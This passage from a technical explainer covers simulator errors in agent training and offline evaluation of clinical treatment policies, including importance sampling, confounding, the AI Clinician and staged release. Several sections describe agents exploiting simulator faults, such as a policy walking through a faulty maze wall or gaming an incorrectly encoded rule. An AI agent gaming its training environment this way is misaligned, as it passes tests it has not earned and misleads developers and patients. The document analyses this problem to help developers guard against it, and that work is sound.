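EnvSimBench gives the simulator the true state at every step. A simulator used to train agents usually has to infer the state from the history of the attempt, which includes its own earlier replies. If it wrongly confirms a payment at step 3, that confirmation becomes part of its input at step 4, and it may then report that the order has shipped. The prize-or-frog game involved a similar self-delusion, in which a model treated its own guess as evidence.

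Small error rates therefore matter over long tasks. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, 61% of 50-step attempts are free of errors. The best result among the seven large models in EnvSimBench was 72% for a single change. At that rate, only 19% of 5-step attempts would be free of errors.

In practice the simulator's error rate also changes as the agent learns. The simulator's training data come from demonstrations, earlier agents and random behaviour. A better agent finds new routes through a website and a worse one makes mistakes that nobody recorded, so in both cases the simulator has to predict pages for sequences unlike any in its data. Such errors are often detectable in a robot simulator, because the predicted motion diverges or the ensemble disagrees, but a language model usually continues with a fluent, plausible page. In DreamGym's transfer tests, agents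 trained this way on WebShop did better on WebArena than agents that had learned to imitate WebArena demonstrations, but agents trained on either web environment did much worse on ALFWorld's household tasks.

### Comparing the remedies

Retrieval gives the simulator real examples to follow. In DreamGym, it added 4.7 points on WebShop and 3.6 on WebArena. It helps least in unfamiliar situations, where it is needed most, because the store of examples has no close match. DreamGym also adds its own generated trajectories to the store, so a false transition can later serve as an example. Developers could label generated entries and retrieve real ones first.

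**Executable environments** compute the result of each action instead of predicting it. In LOGIGEN, a language model turns written business rules into a database that enforces them. If flights over $1,000 need a manager's approval, the database rejects a ticket without it, whatever the agent says. Because the database's state is known exactly, the reward can also measure partial progress. If four rows differ from the target at the start and only one differs later, the agent has made 75% of the progress. Ordinary GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, including mistakes that the agent later corrected, so Zeng and colleagues subtract from the advantage of any turn that reduces progress or breaks a rule.

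Code can contain errors too. A language model may encode a rule incorrectly when it writes the database, and an agent can exploit the error. But the error is the same every time, and a programmer can find and fix it. Executable environments are the best choice where the rules can be written down, as in booking or banking systems. They offer little help in simulating people, so LOGIGEN still needs a simulated customer.

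**Restricted outputs** make the simulator's task smaller. Liu and colleagues have it list only the changes to the state, and an ordinary program applies them, so nothing else can change by accident. With this format and 6,230 training examples, a 4-billion-parameter model predicted 45.3% of states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. But when the state had five changes, it was right only 2% of the time. The method also requires the tool's code, and a developer who has that code can usually run it instead. Without the code, the simulator must also infer the rules, so it is likely to be less accurate.

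**Varied simulators** keep an agent from relying on the quirks of one. The clearest evidence is the two temperatures in LOGIGEN. Zeng and colleagues also recommend using several language models as customers, with a range of personalities and interruptions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose varying the tools as well, with timeouts, incomplete replies and misleadingly similar tools. They also point to language, citing a study in which GPT-5's error rate in using tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests came in Chinese instead of English, partly because models copied Chinese words into fields that accept only English. Variation cannot remove an error that all the simulators share, such as incorrect information about how refunds work.

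*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) describes simulators that make variation easier to control. Most language models write from left to right, but these simulators fill in gaps in any order, so a developer can set one detail, such as a delivery date, and have the model write the rest of the reply to fit. Agents trained in these simulators improved by up to 47 percentage points in three environments that were absent from the simulators' training data. The gain is relative to the same agents before training, so it does not show how they would compare with agents trained in the real environments.

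**Periodic real trials** can reveal errors nobody anticipated, which none of the other remedies can do. In DreamGym's transfer runs, Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter agent on 5,000 real transitions after its simulated practice, which raised its WebShop score with GRPO from 63.9% to 75.0%. A developer could also spread such trials through training and use the results to correct the simulator, as the active agents did in the DreamerV3 experiments. Even a few trials help a developer decide when to stop training. If the score in the simulator keeps rising while the score outside it falls, the agent is learning the simulator's faults. In LOGIGEN, a test with a second customer every hundred steps would have revealed this soon after step 700.

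The "real" environments used to test agents in these studies are still at least partly artificial. DreamGym, Simia-RL and Deshpande's agents took their final tests in the benchmarks' own programs, so the simulators that trained them played no part in those tests. But WebShop, ALFWorld, WebArena, OfficeBench and AppWorld are research environments with fixed tasks and no paying customers. LOGIGEN's agents worked on a real database with a simulated customer, and EnvSimBench tested simulators without training any agents in them. Passing such tests shows that an agent's skills transfer from one artificial environment to another, but working on a live website or with a real customer would be a further shift.

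## Testing the agent before deployment and limiting harm afterwards

A high score in the simulator where an agent was trained is weak evidence that the agent will do well after deployment, because the score may come from model exploitation. For example, a policy that walks through the faulty wall of the maze will pass every test in that maze.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a simulator's value for testing an agent depends on how independent it is of that agent. If an agent was trained on hospital records, a simulator fitted to the same records is a poor check, because missing data and unrecorded reasons for treatment decisions mislead both. For a language-model agent, independence requires at least that a different model plays the customer.

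Developers have three better sources of evidence:

- *A supervised real trial* is the strongest. It records what happens when people follow the agent's choices, and random assignment removes confounding. It is also slow and expensive, and it exposes people to the agent's mistakes.
- *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's value from logged data. The outcomes are real, but they followed other people's choices. It ranks second if the log contains many decisions like the agent's.
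- *An independently built simulator* can put the agent in any situation, including dangerous ones, but its outcomes are only as accurate as its builders' knowledge. It ranks above off-policy evaluation when the log contains few of the agent's choices.

The sensible order of use is the order of risk, with the trial last.

### Reweighting the log

The basic method of off-policy evaluation is *importance sampling*. The value of a new policy is its average total reward, R, over the sequences τ that it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of each sequence under the behaviour policy gives

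J(new) = Σ P_new(τ) · R(τ) = Σ P_log(τ) · [ P_new(τ) / P_log(τ) ] · R(τ)

The last expression is an average over sequences from the behaviour policy, which are the ones in the log. The ratio in brackets is the weight of a sequence. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both its top and its bottom, so they cancel and nobody has to know them:

w(τ) = product over steps of π_new(a | s) / π_log(a | s)

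Suppose doctors gave 75 of 100 similar patients a low dose, and 60 of them survived. The other 25 got a high dose, and 15 survived. A new policy would give the high dose 75% of the time. Each low-dose patient then has a weight of 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, and each high-dose patient a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The estimated survival rate is (60/3 + 15 × 3) / 100 = 65%, compared with 75% under the doctors.

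The weights become extreme over many steps. Suppose the agent always picks the same action in a given state, and the behaviour policy picks that action half the time. The probability that a 20-step episode matches the agent's choices at every step is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A log of 10,000 episodes has only about a 1% chance of containing a match. If none match, every weight is zero and so is the estimate, however good the agent is. If one matches, its weight is 1,048,576, and a reward of 1 for that episode makes the estimate about 105, although no policy can earn more than 1. If the behaviour policy instead agreed with the agent 90% of the time, about 1,200 of the episodes would match.

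*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed rewards, but if only one patient's record matches the agent's choices, the estimate is that patient's outcome. Another variant weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point. This helps with early rewards but not with a final outcome such as death.

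All these versions require the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Ordinary importance sampling in effect gives a missing action a reward of zero. This makes the policy look worse than it is if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, but better if death counts as −1 and survival as 0, because the estimate then leaves out the harm of untried doses.

### Effective sample size and doubly robust estimates

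The effective sample size, introduced above for conformal prediction, measures how much usable data the log contains after weighting. In the two-dose example, it is 43 for the 100 patients. If the same probabilities applied independently at every step, each further step would divide it by about 2.3. A log of 10,000 records would have an effective sample size of about 145 after 5 steps and 2 after 10.

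A *doubly robust* estimate uses a value model, Q̂, for most of the work and the weighted records only to correct it. For a single decision it is the average over the log of

Σ π_new(a | s) · Q̂(s, a) + w · [ r − Q̂(s, a_log) ]

Suppose the value model correctly predicts a survival rate of 80% for the low dose but predicts 70% for the high dose, which is 10 points too high. The model alone gives the new policy an estimated survival rate of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 70 = 72.5%. The correction averages zero for low-dose patients and 3 × −10 = −30 points for the quarter of patients who got the high dose, so it lowers the estimate by 7.5 points, to 65%. The corrected estimate is right on average if either the value model or the action probabilities are right. It also varies less than importance sampling when the value model is good, because the weights multiply small errors instead of whole rewards.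 If an action is missing from the log, there is no correction for it, and the estimate depends on the model's extrapolation.

### What hidden confounding does to each method

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill in a way the records omit. Severely ill patients survive 50% of the time and the others 90%, whichever dose they get. Doctors can see at the bedside who is severely ill, so they give the high dose to 80% of those patients and 20% of the rest. Of 100 patients, 50 get the low dose, of whom 10 are severely ill and 40 are less ill. In this low-dose group, 41 survive.

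Importance sampling therefore estimates that always giving the low dose would save 82% of patients, but the true figure is 70%. The effective sample size of 50 is adequate, and more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A doubly robust estimate is also 82%, because its value model and action probabilities both leave out the severity of the illness. A simulator fitted to these records has the same fault. A simulator built from physiology or randomized trials can avoid it, and a trial that assigns doses at random avoids it.

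### The AI Clinician and its evaluation

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known sepsis agent, the AI Clinician, which was designed to suggest doses of fluids and vasopressors. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, it learned from the records of 96,000 US patients, and its decisions matched or were better than the doctors' 98% of the time. That retrospective comparison relied on estimates of what the system's choices would have achieved, and no patient had received treatment on its advice.

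Oberst and Sontag, drawing on guidelines by Gottesman and colleagues, name three weaknesses of such evaluations: confounding, small effective sample sizes, and no explanation of why a policy scores well. Another criticism is that the AI Clinician, like much of the sepsis research that followed, used four-hour time steps, although doctors don't act on a four-hour schedule.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measures how grouping events into fixed time intervals distorts the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin. Nurses and doctors typically raised the insulin 14 minutes after a high glucose reading, so the reading and the response usually fall into the same interval. Because the state comes from the previous interval, the high glucose looks like a result of the insulin increase instead of its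 cause. This reversal affected more than 70% of these pairs of readings and responses. Averaging the readings within an interval also hides emergencies. For example, glucose readings of 3 and 9 mmol/L average to a normal 6, although 3 is dangerously low.

Frost and colleagues tested the effect on agents in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. They modified the simulator to vary the time between decisions, then used three offline methods to train agents on its records. With four-hour intervals, every agent did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timings.

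The researchers then estimated the agents' rewards by *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a value function for a fixed policy towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the policy would take next. On the grouped data, the estimated rewards were 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for agents that in fact only matched or fell below it. On the original timings, the estimates were reasonably accurate. The evaluation failed on the grouped data because it used the same distorted records as the training. The simulator chose decision times at random, unlike real doctors, so the size of the effect in hospitals may differ. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) also reports that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable sepsis policies overall.

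### Looking for promises that are too good

Oberst and Sontag built a case in which a bad policy passes the standard evaluations. Their simulated sepsis patients have four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. A patient goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies when three are abnormal. One in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate. The simulated doctor had all of this information and chose the best treatment 95% of the time. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records and trained a policy on the rest.

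The new policy scored higher than the doctor under both weighted importance sampling and a model learned from the records. When the researchers ran it in the simulator, it did worse than the doctor. They had set up the model so that every untried action was fatal, and the policy never chose one, so untried actions did not cause the poor result.

They then used a Gumbel-max model to predict what would have happened to each recorded patient under the new policy. The average predicted outcome was as optimistic as before, but a doctor could now compare each prediction with the patient's chart. The model predicted that 10% of the patients, all of whom had died, would most likely have gone home. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Because diabetes and glucose fluctuations are fairly rare and neither was included in the model's data, it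 had learned that stopping all treatment would probably lead to discharge whenever the other three signs were normal.

The choice of causal model affects which patients are selected for review, so the 10% does not estimate lives saved. Counterfactuals are still suited to selecting these patients, because the list only has to contain revealing cases. The chart also has to include the information the agent lacked. If nobody had measured glucose, a reviewer would have had much less evidence. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated the method on simulated patients and did not test whether real doctors would spot the fault.

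### Evidence from clinics in 2025 and 2026

In a larger retrospective study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) built an agent to decide when patients on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, should also get a second one, vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 from 227 other hospitals. The agent would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that the agent's reward was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In a separate analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the agent's rule.

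There are several reasons for caution. Among 628 Californian patients kept out of training, the interval for the difference in reward ran from −48 to 129, which includes zero. The association between agreement with the rule and mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, or when they gave all parts of the reward equal weight. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and survival by a risk ratio of at least 1.46 each. The model left out the source of the infection and the time doctors took to control it, and either might be linked that strongly to both.

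An evaluation also cannot reveal that a reward is wrong if it uses that same reward. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, notes that the agent lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, and that these numbers had no empirical basis. Before discounting, 20 reductions would cancel out a death.

Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Two trials address its main advice, to start vasopressin early, but neither tests the agent. VASSPR, listed by the University of Aberdeen, compares a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. According to Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the Cleveland Clinic's CASPER-Pilot plans to enrol 300 patients and uses software in the hospital's record system to assign them to early or standard treatment.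 It was recruiting in March 2026. If early vasopressin proves better, that will support the advice but won't show that an agent times it better than a doctor. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* quotes Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, who draws the same distinction.

Prospective tests of the agents are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three included a prospective trial on people (one of them on insulin doses), two used a simulated environment, and 45 relied on past records alone.

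### Adding experts' predictions

When the log lacks the treatments an agent would choose, a developer can ask doctors what would have happened under them. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows that adding the answers as extra records causes bias even when every answer is correct. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient. The first always earns a reward of 1 and the second 0, whatever the treatment, so every policy is worth 0.5. The log has one patient of each kind. A doctor correctly says that the first patient would also have earned 1 under the other treatment. If this answer is added as a third record, the first kind of patient appears twice as often as the second, and a new policy can seem to be worth 2/3.

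Their remedy is to divide each patient's single unit of weight between the real outcome and the expert's predictions. With a prediction for every alternative and equal weights, the estimate for one decision becomes

π_new(a_log | s) · r + Σ π_new(a | s) · g(a)

where the sum runs over the actions not taken and g(a) is the expert's prediction for action a. Each patient now counts once, so the mix of patients stays as it was in the log.

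When treatment involves a sequence of decisions, the expert has to predict the total reward if the patient got the other treatment now and the *agent* made every later decision. Doctors are more likely to predict what would happen under their own later care. Tang and Wiens tested both kinds of prediction on the sepsis simulator with 1,000 recorded patients, and also tried to correct the doctor-based predictions with a model fitted to the log. The last column shows how often each method was right about whether a policy was better than the behaviour policy.

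| Method | Typical error in value | Effective sample size | Rank correlation with true values | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, no predictions | 0.113 | 77 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Predictions added as extra records | 0.128 | 207 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Weight divided, predictions assume the agent's later care | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Weight divided, predictions assume the doctors' later care | 0.070 | 994 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
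| The same, with correction | 0.028 | 994 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

Adding the predictions as records nearly tripled the effective sample size but made the judgements no better than chance. A large effective sample is therefore not evidence that annotated data are sound.

A computer program stood in for the experts in this experiment. Random errors in its answers did little harm, but real doctors may share a mistaken belief about a drug, and such errors don't average out. With equal weights, the share of an expert's error that enters the estimate for an action is 1 minus the probability that doctors chose that action. The whole error therefore enters for a dose doctors never gave, which is also the dose the expert has the least experience with. The workload is also heavy, since annotating every alternative for 1,000 patients, with 25 possible treatments at each of 18 decisions, would take 432,000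 predictions. Tang and Wiens suggest filling in missing annotations with a model, and using annotations only for policies that have already passed the checks on recorded data.

### Releasing the agent in stages

No test on past data can rule out surprises, so a careful release limits the harm each one can do. The AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in stages, according to the registry description carried by Syfrah. In the first study, off-duty intensive-care doctors reviewed the system's recommendations for batches of patient data, a set-up known as *shadow mode* because the advice has no effect on care. In the second, the system was to run in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. The registry entry for the second study, given in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, describes an observational study with 64 planned participants that was due to end in June 2023. The entry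 dates from February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown.

After shadow mode, the agent can advise on a narrow set of cases, with a doctor approving each decision. The first cases should be those where the log contains many similar patients who received the recommended treatment. If 80% of such patients survive, the estimated survival rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 records and 20 points with 4 records. Developers can widen the set as outcomes come in. For cases outside the set, the program hands the decision to a person or to a *fallback policy*, a simple rule that people already trust, such as the hospital's standard protocol or, for a vehicle, a controlled stop.

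The program needs a detector for unfamiliar states so that it can hand over when one occurs. The density models and ensembles described earlier can be used for this once they have been tested on records from another hospital or period. The detector should assess the state and the proposed action together, because the program may propose an unfamiliar dose for a patient whose state is familiar.

The log from this period is more useful than the original one if it records the state the agent received, its recommendation, the treatment given, the outcome and the reason for any override. If doctors mostly override the agent for patients they fear will die, patients whose doctors followed the advice will do better even if the advice is worthless. The recorded reasons help to expose this bias. Where doctors consider two treatments equally acceptable, the agent can choose between them at random and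 record the probability of each choice. Those decisions are free of hidden confounding, and their importance weights are exact. A retrained agent is a new policy, so it has to pass the tests again.

### False alarms and late handovers

Unfamiliar states are rare, so even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 decisions involve an unfamiliar state, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It will raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Staff who find nothing wrong in about five cases out of six will start to dismiss the alarms, and every needless handover takes up their time and loses any benefit the agent would have brought. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar states.

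Hospitals have met this problem with programs that only predict sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review of such tools, reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught 33% of cases in an independent test and that 12% of its alarms were correct. The review also describes a more successful system, TREWS. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors acted on its alert within three hours than among those whose alerts went unaddressed. Doctors chose which alerts to act on, so confounding may explain part of this difference.

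A correct alarm can also come too late. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, plans a path through it and has too little time to stop. Similarly, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres if detection takes half a second, and another 40 if a person needs two seconds to take over. If braking takes 25 metres more, the car stops after 75 metres and would hit an obstacle 50 metres ahead. Automatic braking without the handover would stop it in 35 metres.

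In medicine the delay can be hours. An agent that acts every four hours may give too much fluid at noon, when the patient's state looks ordinary, and the detector may find nothing unusual until four o'clock. The doctor then takes over a patient in worse condition, and nobody can undo the dose. The check therefore has to run before the action and test whether the fallback could still prevent harm from the likely next states. *Shielding*, which blocks actions that fail a safety check, works this way, but it needs a model of what is safe, and that model can be wrong. Developers should also test the fallback from the states in which the agent hands over, since these are harder than the ones where the fallback usually starts.

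### What a reviewer should ask for

- A test on data or a simulator that played no part in training or in the choice of settings, with an account of what the two still have in common, such as hospitals, time steps or rewards.
- The number of recorded cases behind each common recommendation, and the share of recommendations that have none.
- The estimated value of the new policy and of current practice, with intervals, effective sample sizes and the largest weight on any one record.
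- The same estimates from a second method, and with different time steps, discount factors and reward weights.
- A list of reasons for past decisions that the log omits, and how strong one of them would have to be to overturn the result.
- Expert review of the cases with the largest promised benefit, using information that the agent did not have.
- If experts predicted outcomes, the exact question they answered, and the estimate without their answers.
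- Results from shadow mode and from a controlled trial, including harms. If no trial exists, the developer should present the benefit as an estimate.
- The detector's missed cases and false alarms per day, and the time from an alarm to effective control compared with the time in which harm can occur.
- The outcomes after handover, the conditions for stopping the agent, and the name of the person who can stop it.
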